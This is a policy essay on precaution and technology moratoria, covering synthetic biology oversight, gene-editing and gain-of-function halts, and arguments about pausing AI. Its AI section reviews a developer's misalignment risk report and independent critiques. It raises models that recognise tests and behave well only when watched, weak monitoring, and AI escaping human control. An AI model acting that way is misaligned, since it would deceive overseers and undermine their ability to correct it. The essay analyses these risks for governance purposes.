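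The commission rejected a moratorium mainly on the grounds that synthetic biology did not necessarily raise radically new risks, because in many ways it extended genetic engineering. Regulators generally assessed a new organism by applying the rules for its known relatives, and this appeared to have worked. The comparison is reasonable for a familiar bacterium with one altered gene, but less reassuring for an organism designed to have a trait that its relatives lack. The commission wrote that predicting what a cell will do from its gene sequence alone was "very difficult and often impossible", and said that regulators would need to check whether the comparison still worked as the field advanced.

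The commission also thought existing bodies were well placed to oversee the field. The Environmental Protection Agency handled chemical safety, the Food and Drug Administration handled food and medicines, and the Department of Agriculture handled crops. The commission saw no need for a new agency "at this time, if ever", and asked the White House to coordinate the existing ones. Yet it also asked the government to review, within 18 months, gaps in how the agencies assessed the release of synthetic organisms, including whether anyone should be able to release one without a risk assessment. Its confidence in existing oversight therefore came before the evidence that might have supported it, and depended on the agencies doing the work.

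American oversight often applied only to researchers who took federal money or needed approval to sell a product, so an amateur who did neither could escape it. The commission answered that amateurs posed no serious risk at present of building completely novel organisms, and that the government should consider making some rules mandatory for everyone if reviews found serious unmanaged dangers.

The commission's remaining reason was freedom. It wanted "only as much oversight as is truly necessary", partly because restrictions could stop researchers from developing better safeguards. This repeats the objection about scope, and it has some force here because researchers have to engineer a safer organism before anyone can test it. But it is a much stronger argument against halting laboratory research than against halting release.

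### How far a suicide gene can be trusted

The commission considered one worst case in which engineered blue-green algae, grown for fuel in a company's outdoor ponds, leak into a river and outcompete the native species. To prevent this, engineers could add a "suicide gene", which kills the cell unless a chemical present only in the pond keeps the gene switched off. They could also make the algae dependent on a nutrient that does not exist outside the facility.

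The commission was inconsistent about how well this would work. Early in its report, it described the human capacity to control released synthetic organisms as "promising but unproven". In the passage on algae, it said that some of the proposed approaches were "clearly sufficient to neutralize the risk of release". In its recommendations, it called them "options only", for use after rigorous testing. The first and third statements are broadly consistent, but the second is much stronger, and it appears where a worried reader would look for reassurance.

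In an invented example, a pond holds 10¹⁵ algal cells, and mutation has broken the suicide gene in one of every 10⁸. If the pond floods, ten million cells survive, and all their descendants inherit the broken gene. If the algae instead had two suicide genes that failed independently, both would fail in only one cell in 10¹⁶, and the expected number of survivors would fall to 0.1. A safeguard that is hopeless alone can therefore be fairly good in a pair. This depends on the genes failing independently, because a single mutation that disabled both would bring back the first result. Whether they do fail independently has to be tested in conditions like those of a real pond.

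### The objections of 58 organisations

On 16 December 2010, 58 organisations from 22 countries, many of them branches of Friends of the Earth, wrote to the commission's chair, Amy Gutmann. They repeated an earlier call for a moratorium on the release and commercial use of synthetic organisms. This moratorium was narrower than the halt the commission had rejected, because laboratory research could have continued.

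They objected to suicide genes because a gene that kills its owner is a disadvantage, so natural selection favours any cell that loses it. They said that a main study behind the idea was at an early stage, with no field tests. They also complained that the commission had heard from only one ecologist, Allison Snow, and had mostly ignored her. Snow had testified that organisms that seem weak can evolve to become more successful, that it is extremely hard to predict which ones will do harm, and that nobody can take them back after release.

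That last point is the most damaging to prudent vigilance. Monitoring helps when people can act on what they find. A manufacturer can withdraw a drug that has side effects, but a biologist who finds engineered algae spreading through a river system is too late to undo the problem. Nearly all the protection against such harms has to come from the assessment before release, which relies on comparing the organism with known relatives. That comparison is weakest for the most novel organisms.

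The groups also objected that prudent vigilance was a new idea with no agreed definition or legal precedent, whereas governments had written precaution into treaties. Two months earlier, the 193 parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had agreed to apply precaution to synthetic organisms. The United States has never joined that convention, so the agreement carried little legal weight there. The missing definition was a more serious problem, because the commission promised ways to limit a technology "when necessary" without saying what would make it necessary. Critics therefore could not tell whether prudent vigilance would ever stop anything.

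The commission's report addresses several of these objections. The groups were unfair to claim that it relied solely on self-destruct mechanisms to prevent environmental harm, since it also recommended risk assessment, staged releases and monitoring. They called self-regulation no regulation, and pointed out that synthetic biologists had tried to write their own rules in 2006 and failed to agree. The commission accepted that self-governance could not deal with every risk. But it noted that most companies selling synthetic DNA belonged to industry groups that had drawn up guidelines for screening orders and customers, and it thought that people in a laboratory were usually the first to notice something wrong. It may have given this too much weight when it wrote that a culture of responsibility could do more than any other single strategy.

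The best argument against a moratorium on all commercial use was that it could have delayed a malaria drug as well as the algae ponds. Malaria was killing between 700,000 and a million people a year, mostly young children in sub-Saharan Africa, and the plant that yields the drug artemisinin was scarce and expensive. Researchers had engineered bacteria to make a chemical that could be converted into artemisinin, and a manufacturer expected to start selling the result in 2012.

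The groups also had trouble saying when their moratorium would end. At the start of their letter, they wanted it to last until "all" the environmental and socio-economic impacts had been thoroughly studied, which is close to the impossible condition that the commission attacked. By the end of the letter, they asked only for a better understanding and properly updated regulation. Neither side considered in detail a halt on open-air release that would let production in closed tanks continue. Snow's warning about irreversibility supports such a halt, and the malaria drug is not an argument against it. The groups would probably have found it too weak, because they thought organisms would inevitably also escape from factories.

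### When nobody knows the probabilities

Andy Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, has a scheme that helps to explain why the two sides talked past each other. He asks how well people know the possible outcomes of a technology and how well they know the probabilities. The answers give four states of knowledge:

- **Risk:** people can list the outcomes and have good grounds for the probabilities, as insurers do with car accidents.
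- **Uncertainty:** they can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities. The escaped algae are an example.
- **Ambiguity:** the probabilities may be clear enough, but people disagree about what the outcomes are or which of them count as harm. If a biofuel company takes over grazing land, it may see cheap fuel where the herders see a loss.
- **Ignorance:** people don't know the probabilities and can't list the outcomes either. When manufacturers introduced the chemicals that later damaged the ozone layer, nobody had ozone loss on a list of dangers to check.

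One technology can present all four at once. Stirling objects that officials tend to treat everything as risk, because risk is what their methods can handle, and that their assessments then look more precise than the knowledge behind them.

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to allow the algae ponds. The ponds would bring $50 million in benefits, but if the algae took over the local rivers, the damage would be $5 billion. Three competent experts disagree about how likely that is.

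| Estimated probability | Expected damage | Benefit minus expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.5 million | +$49.5 million |
| 0.2% | $10 million | +$40 million |
| 4% | $200 million | −$150 million |

If the regulator reports the middle estimate, the expected damage from the ponds is $10 million, well below their $50 million in benefits. If she averages the three estimates, the probability is about 1.4% and the expected damage is about $70 million, which exceeds the benefits. The same evidence can make the ponds look worthwhile or not, depending on whether she uses the middle value or the average, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell that this choice determined the result.

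The regulator has to decide, and any decision implies some view of the probability. But instead of estimating that probability, she could report the break-even point, which here is 1%, and say that the ponds are worth allowing only if the chance of a takeover is below that. This shows people what they would have to believe to support the ponds, and shows experts which disagreement is worth resolving.

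A break-even point doesn't help with ignorance, when a possible outcome is missing from the table. Stirling recommends responding to ignorance with monitoring, flexibility and reversible choices. Monitoring and flexibility are close to what the commission proposed, so his scheme is not simply an argument against prudent vigilance. The algae ponds, however, are not a reversible choice.

### Testing the claim on AI

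AI developers now publish documents that make this kind of argument at length. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company had called this risk very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

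Anthropic divided its case into eight claims and graded most of them with words such as "unlikely" or "low". For example, it called severe and pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice "very unlikely". It cited four lines of evidence, each of which it thought made such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Adding them up is legitimate if they are independent, but they add much less if they share a weakness. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This could be a shared weakness, because a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested could undermine several kinds of evidence at once.

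Parts of the argument resemble the commission's. Some of the evidence comes from experience with earlier Anthropic models, which take the place of the known relatives in the commission's argument. One of the eight claims is that the company's account of the possible threats is sufficient. In Stirling's terms, the company is claiming not to be in a state of ignorance, which is among the hardest things to show.

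METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

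Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

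So the rating was probably right, but the implied reason for it was probably wrong. The reason matters because a good safeguard might still work on next year's model, whereas a limit on capability lasts only until somebody trains a better one. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

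METR had reached mixed verdicts of this kind before. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers thought that some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident, and they too relied partly on the model's limited capabilities. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on the company's original evidence alone. That evidence included an internal survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because later tests, and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field, supported Anthropic's conclusion.

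Outsiders can't easily check these judgments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its October assessment of AI-driven research, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be a fair reason, but it leaves the public relying on METR's account of what Anthropic told it. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove.

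### When the description is justified

A risk is low if harm is unlikely as things stand, whereas it is controllable if people could prevent or limit the harm should the danger grow. Showing that a risk is controllable therefore requires evidence about the safeguards and how people would respond. METR's October review supports the claim that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but offers rather little support for the claim that it was controllable.

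The malaria drug probably met the higher standard. The engineered bacteria belonged to a well-studied species and lived in closed tanks, where workers could test the seals and kill the contents if something went wrong. The algae ponds did not meet it in 2010, because the safeguard had not been field-tested and nobody could retrieve the algae. The recombinant DNA scientists had met the standard a generation earlier.

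A safeguard also has to be switched on. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against bioweapon requests in May 2025, but The Next Web reported from the company's disclosure that the filters did not cover its contractors' chats until April 2026. Anyone who judged the risk in those eleven months by the existence of the filters would have overestimated their coverage.

Monitoring supports a claim of control if it can detect trouble before the harm is done and someone is required to act on it. It sometimes leads to action. After a series of incidents with misaligned models in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, according to Cotra. But the companies chose when to slow down and by how much. A threshold set in advance leaves them less discretion if people can agree on when a model has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated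 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

None of this requires proof that nothing can go wrong, an impossible condition that the commission was right to reject. If the most pessimistic expert on the algae had said 0.5% instead of 4%, all three estimates would have been under the 1% break-even point, and the regulator could have approved the ponds without working out which expert was right. Nobody yet has a method that would produce such a credible range for the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

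## What is the case for halting a technology before harm is proven?

When nobody can give a credible range for a technology's risk, officials can treat the missing evidence as a reason to continue or to stop. People who favor stopping rarely claim proof that the technology is dangerous. They make five arguments, and someone can accept any one of them without the others.

| Premises | Conclusion |
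|---|---|
| Nobody could undo the harm, and people may learn about it while they wait. | Waiting has value even if the technology is probably safe. |
| Investment, users and copies of a technology accumulate. | Stopping costs least at the beginning. |
| Safety research takes time and is behind. | A halt lets it catch up. |
| Developers profit from the technology and know most about it. | They should have to show that it is safe. |
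| Other people would suffer the harm, and nobody has asked them. | Developers should wait for their agreement. |

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy made several of these arguments in his 2000 essay. He wrote that governments had developed the 20th century's weapons of mass destruction in government laboratories, whereas companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit. He feared that knowledge alone would soon be enough to cause mass destruction, and that self-replicating machines or microbes would keep spreading after somebody noticed the mistake. He also argued that nobody could take the knowledge back once it was out.

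Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Moving to other planets would leave most people behind. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed a shield that would work like an immune system for the biosphere, but Joy thought the shield might attack the biosphere itself.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, replied that the technologies were inevitable. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) argued for ethical guidelines and oversight instead of a halt. Joy's model, the American decision to abandon biological weapons, was already a counterexample to the claim of inevitability. These weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so a country that invented new ones would be arming its enemies. Unlike most arguments for a unilateral halt, this one holds whatever rivals do. It is harder to apply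 to technologies that also have valuable civilian uses, and Joy accepted that checking compliance would take inspections on an unprecedented scale.

He thought that molecular assemblers, machines that build things (including copies of themselves) from individual molecules, were quite likely within 20 years, but 20 years later nobody had built one. Halting nanotechnology in 2000 would have given up two decades of benefits to prevent a danger that did not arise in that time.

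### What a year of waiting is worth

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. In an invented example, a technology brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 5%. Proceeding now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

This is positive, so a regulator who had to choose between proceeding now and never proceeding should proceed. But she could also wait a year. Suppose that waiting cuts the benefit to 9, and that if the technology is dangerous, people find this out during the year with probability *d* and abandon it at no further cost. Waiting is then worth

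0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 × (1 − *d*) = 3.55 + 5*d*

which exceeds 4.5 when *d* is above 19%. A year's halt can therefore be a good decision even though the technology is 95% likely to be safe, provided the year has roughly a one-in-five chance of exposing a real danger.

The result depends on the harm being irreversible. If people could withdraw the technology at the first sign of harm, limiting the loss to 5 instead of 100, proceeding would be worth 9.25. Waiting would be worth only 8.55 even if the year was certain to expose any danger.

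Now suppose there is a probability *r* that a rival goes ahead anyway, which would make the lesson useless. Waiting is the better choice only if *d*(1 − *r*) exceeds 19%. If *d* is 50%, *r* has to be below 62%. If *d* is 25%, *r* has to be below 24%. So the chance that rivals would continue can defeat the case for waiting, but how high it has to be depends on how much people expect to learn.

The example assumes that the 5% is known, which it rarely is, and that no false alarm would make people abandon a safe technology. It also treats a loss of 100 as ten times as important as a gain of 10, although many people would give more weight to avoiding a disaster. A real rival might bring the benefits sooner, take less care, or stop after seeing the evidence. The example also assumes that nobody learns anything by using the technology.

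### Technology speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a paper by two MIT economists, models the regulation of a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that may be beneficial or harmful. The firm can never scale back down. The model includes two ways of learning about the technology. Scaling up produces information, which is called learning by doing, but it risks making a harmful technology permanently larger. In learning by waiting, information arrives with time while the scale stays the same, as when a side effect takes years to appear. Waiting delays any benefits.

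The firm knows more than the regulator but is more willing to take risks, either because others bear part of the harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains. The regulator could tax the firm, cap its activity, or do both. She doesn't know what the firm will learn, so she looks for the rule that performs best in the worst case.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that under an adaptive speed limit, a firm's private knowledge can only improve on the regulator's own plan. The regulator caps how far the technology may go at each date and moves the cap as her evidence changes. She sets it at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, given only her own evidence. Below the cap she charges nothing. If the firm goes slower than the cap allows, it has a reason to hesitate, and because the firm is more willing to gamble than society is, that reason should worry society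 at least as much. They also prove that, for a technology with a finite number of levels, this is the only rule that is equally robust and that the regulator would never want to abandon later.

In this model, a moratorium is a period in which the cap does not rise. Pausing makes sense as long as people learn enough in the meantime to justify the delay. If they can learn the important things only by scaling up, the regulator should raise the cap a little and observe the results. The model therefore supports halts between steps much better than it supports a permanent ban.

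Regulators also have reason to set a hard limit rather than rely on taxes alone, because the limit caps the damage from a problem that *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) calls weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident, so it continues, even though a regulator with the same belief would stop. This is most dangerous when harm would be sudden and extreme, as with an engineered pandemic, because the first proof of harm may be the disaster itself.

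In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator can always enforce the cap, and no foreign rival can ignore it. They leave open where to set limits, how to monitor them and who should decide. They also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. What people learned from scaling is a good reason for that judgment. The absence of significant harm is a weaker one, because a halt to prevent harm that has a 5% chance of happening will look unnecessary 95% of the time, even if it was the right decision.

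### Keeping the ability to stop

Joy used the atomic bomb as an example of entrenchment. American scientists began working on it because they feared Hitler would get one, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thought the most likely reason was momentum, because the first test was nearly ready.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, studies technologies that governments and companies could have built but didn't. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he observed that unilateral restraint seemed easier when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff, and produced nothing profitable along the way. It also seemed easier when a single institution controlled the work. AI mostly lacks these features, since companies sell each version while they build the next. Maas wanted restraint kept as a backup strategy in case nobody can make advanced AI safe, but he did not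 conclude that anyone should halt AI.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call on governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards smarter-than-human AI as a likely cause of human extinction. Delay makes stopping such projects harder because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so inspectors would have to monitor more of the world's computers. Nobody can recall a model or method once it has spread.

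The off switch is easier to defend than an immediate halt because people who doubt the danger can support it too. It would still have drawbacks, and Barnett and Scher concede that somebody could abuse it for authoritarian ends. The argument from entrenchment also faces the Collingridge dilemma, because a technology is easiest to stop when people know least about its danger.

### Whether safety research would use the time well

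A halt may let researchers fix a danger as well as discover it. In the example above, a fix is slightly better than a warning because people still get the benefit of 9. If a year's work has more than about a 17% chance of making a dangerous technology safe, waiting is the better choice even if nobody learns anything else.

Barnett and Scher argue that AI safety needs far more than a year, and possibly decades, because researchers can't inspect what advanced systems are aiming at or reliably shape those aims. They therefore want a global halt on developing and deploying the most advanced AI until there is "justified confidence" that it won't cause a catastrophe. The halt would exempt narrow systems for biology and medicine. They admit that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for solving the problem with confidence. That is a good reason to worry about carrying on, but it also means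 that nobody can say how much a year's halt would improve safety, or whether the condition for ending the halt can be met.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a regulator who promises that the monthly chance of catastrophe will stay below roughly 1% and that no AI milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. In his scenario, drawn from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

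Without safety research, the final model would exceed the danger ceiling by a factor of about 57, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all of the company's computing power, each halving would take about three months, for a total of about 17 months, and the company has at most 30 months for everything. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises. One policy Gan examines cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8% under favourable enough assumptions. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so his numbers show what supporters of a short pause have to believe without establishing that it is true.

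The timing of a halt matters as well as its length. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) would move quickly until developers can build a human-level general system, then pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to be most productive just after that point, because researchers can then study the system itself. This is sensible if people can study such a system safely. Barnett and Scher doubt that people could control it, so they would stop sooner. A pause at either point would leave people exposed to the models already in use.

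### Proof and consent

The best-known strong version of the precautionary principle is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998. *The Problems with Precaution* (2011), a critical blog post, quotes its requirement that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. The statement also requires decision-makers to include the people who might be affected and to examine every alternative, including no action, so a panel that followed it would have to consider a halt.

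One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that those best placed to learn about a technology often disagree with the regulator about how far to take it, so they have little reason to report honestly. If developers need permission to proceed, they have a reason to produce evidence, although they may still present only the favorable parts.

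In the worked example, proceeding now breaks even when the chance of danger is 1 in 11, so a regulator could require those who want to proceed to give good evidence that the chance is below about 9%, rather than proof that harm is impossible. This is a reasonable request for some technologies, but no accepted method can produce such a figure for advanced AI, so in that case it amounts to a halt until somebody invents one.

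The argument from consent concerns who bears the risk. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the 1954 American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Many of them were Marshall Islanders, who had no real say in the test. Joy gives a more extreme example, the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million and went ahead on everybody's behalf.

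Developers can't ask everyone on Earth, so in practice the argument supports requiring a decision by some body that represents the people at risk. That body might well approve the technology, and the argument doesn't justify continuing a halt regardless of its decision. People with fatal illnesses could also complain that nobody asked them before delaying a cure. The usual answer is that imposing a harm is worse than withholding a benefit. Bostrom leaves this distinction out of his calculations.

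### The lives lost to delay

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average and that success would extend this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below about 33%.

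He then allows for safety research during the wait. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the initial chance of catastrophe, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it (here *r* has nothing to do with rivals), and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after success, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, he would launch at once. With an initial risk of 50%, research that cuts the risk by 10% a year justifies waiting about nine years. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, the best delay is under two years, because the work is soon done. If it manages only 1% a year, waiting isn't worth it.

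Delay also prolongs other dangers that the technology might reduce, as *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* points out. In the worked example, if these dangers raised the loss from a year's delay from 1 to 3, the year would need a 57% chance of exposing a real danger to justify waiting, up from 19%.

This is a serious objection to a halt lasting decades. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, so the loss of every future generation adds nothing to the harm of extinction. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse this view all things considered, and a reader pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The objection is also weaker against a halt that lets narrow medical AI continue, and it barely applies to a pause of a few months before deployment, which Bostrom often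 finds worthwhile.

### When precaution forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because "it leads in no direction at all". Every choice creates some risk, including the choice to do nothing. A regulator who had to forbid anything that might cause harm would have to forbid growing algae for biofuel in ponds, because the algae might escape. She would also have to forbid the ban itself, because producing less biofuel might increase climate damage.

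In *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein objects to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which he notes is not limited to serious or irreversible damage, as the weak version is. His objection mostly doesn't apply to the option-value argument, because that argument counts the losses from waiting as well as from proceeding, and sometimes recommends proceeding.

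The argument about the burden of proof is easier to challenge. If developers must show that their technology is harmless, campaigners could fairly be asked to show that a halt is harmless too. Campaigners can reply that a halt, unlike the escape of an organism, can be reversed. That is a good answer for the technology as a whole, but lifting a halt later doesn't help patients who die while it is in force.

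### Halts that never end

Bostrom also worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent. He compares the people in charge to a swimmer who intends to get into cold water but always wants one more minute. Even without such procrastination, healthy decision-makers with decades ahead of them may prefer to wait, and their successors may feel the same. Competition would usually end such a delay, but a strictly enforced global halt removes competition. This addresses the objection about rivals but also makes the halt harder to end.

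In the worked example, a useful halt can quickly become a bad one as it gets longer. If the benefit falls by 1 each year, a five-year halt needs a 95% chance of exposing a real danger to be worthwhile. A six-year halt is too long even if it is certain to expose the danger. The numbers are invented, but anyone who justifies a halt by what people will learn has to say by when they should have learned it.

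A halt that expires unless officials renew it would be less likely to become permanent, but developers who knew the end date could prepare for it. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

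## Does the record show that moratoria are unworkable?

Past moratoria offer some evidence on whether people will obey a halt and whether it will ever end. Much of it comes from biology, where researchers have argued since the 1970s about suspending parts of their own field. A moratorium can fail because people ignore it, because nobody lifts it, or because it ends before the original dispute is settled. Officials who call moratoria unenforceable are worried that people will ignore them, but open defiance has been rare in the best-known biological cases.

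### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signers asked scientists only to think carefully before splicing in other animal DNA, and they proposed no limits on the rest of the field. Berg and some of his co-signers would have to put off their own experiments.

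The letter had no legal force. But few laboratories could do the work, many of them relied on the same public funders, and the signatories were among the field's leading figures. No violation came to light. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with containment matched to its expected risk. The halt had lasted seven months for most experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976.

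The known violations came later, under the guidelines. In 1977, a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. So the informal halt had fewer known violations than the detailed rules that followed, although the rules covered many more people for much longer.

Asilomar's organisers limited the meeting to laboratory safety, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. This probably made it easier to reach agreement in four days. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, was setting up a secret programme at about that time to make weapons using genetic engineering. The moratorium was not designed to prevent this and did not, so although it is good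 evidence that scientists can police themselves against accidents, it doesn't show that they can restrain a government that wants a weapon.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011, laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. This is gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities, often to learn how a pandemic might start. Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such work in January 2012, and it lasted about a year.

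The US government's funding pause followed in October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories. One may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The pause covered new federal money for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. Officials also asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause ended 38 months later, in December 2017, when the health department met the government's condition for lifting it by adopting a review process for risky proposals.

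The government could enforce the pause fairly easily because it was paying for the research, but the pause did not bind scientists who had private or foreign money. It stopped 21 projects at first, and the NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The safety-research objection was therefore sound for some projects, and officials met it with exemptions instead of lifting the pause. They had more difficulty deciding which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH concluded that experiments with bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which it partly funded, fell outside the pause, and critics have disputed that decision ever since.

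The review process didn't settle whether anyone should do this research. In 2018 officials used it to approve two flu projects without announcing the approvals, and covid-19 then made the subject far more contentious. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. He also suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States until officials wrote a new policy. The order applied to much more than the three types of virus covered in 2014. Officials missed their 120-day deadline for writing the policy, and they can prolong a halt of this kind just by being slow.

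### Europe's unofficial halt on genetically modified crops

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops, although no law prohibited approvals. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and the European Commission ended the halt the next year by approving imports of a modified sweetcorn.

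Companies could not legally sell a crop without approval, so they had little opportunity to defy the halt. American farmers were losing an estimated $300 million a year in maize sales, and in 2003 three exporting countries, the United States, Canada and Argentina, challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization. The EU argued that no moratorium existed. In 2006 a WTO panel found that there had been one and that it had caused "undue delay" in approvals. The panel also ruled against bans in six member countries because the countries had not based them on proper risk assessments.

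The panel objected to the EU's unexplained stalling, which is a narrower ruling than either side sometimes suggests. It did not decide whether modified crops were safe or object to the EU requiring approval before sale. A government that openly announced a halt and published a risk assessment to support it would have a better defence than the EU did.

European farmers still grow very few genetically modified crops. A 2015 law let EU member countries opt out of growing them, and more than half did. Europe's moratorium did end, and governments kept objecting to the crops afterward, so this doesn't show that moratoria never end. It's hard to say whether the moratorium hardened their opposition, because that opposition had led to it.

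### Edited children

The question about human genes that Asilomar had left out became urgent in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children. Three years earlier, a UNESCO bioethics panel had said that people should alter the genome only for medical reasons and "without enacting modifications for descendants", as UN News (2015) reported. He Jiankui ignored such advice, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. No global moratorium was in place, but his case shows that a norm can do little to stop one determined person with access to a fertility clinic.

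In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium. They included Berg, 45 years after his first letter, and two developers of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. They wanted countries to stop anyone from using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to make children. Laboratory research could continue, as could treatments with no heritable effects. The halt would last for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, spent about two years consulting others, explained its reasoning and had broad agreement at home.

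Jennifer Doudna, who had developed CRISPR with Charpentier, did not sign the letter. She preferred strict regulation, and objected that a moratorium was indefinite and offered no path to responsible use. The letter had proposed a fixed term and described what would happen afterwards, so her objection applies more to what the word "moratorium" suggests than to what the letter proposed. Others doubted that any body had the power to impose a global halt, and wanted rules that could change with the science.

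In 2020 a commission set up by the US national academies and Britain's Royal Society recommended conditions for heritable genome editing. It said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. The first uses should be for serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected child who is genetically theirs. An expert committee of the World Health Organization took a similar approach. It had said in 2019 that going ahead would be "irresponsible at this time", but its later report concentrated on how governments should approach the issue. The Center for Genetics and Society's *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing* asks why, given that view, the committee did not endorse a moratorium.

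The commission had in effect recommended a conditional moratorium without using the word. A pathway and a moratorium differ partly in who decides. A pathway sets out what evidence would be enough, which is useful to researchers, but it can also make the eventual use of the technology look like a technical matter. The 2019 letter gave more weight to whether a society wanted the technology at all.

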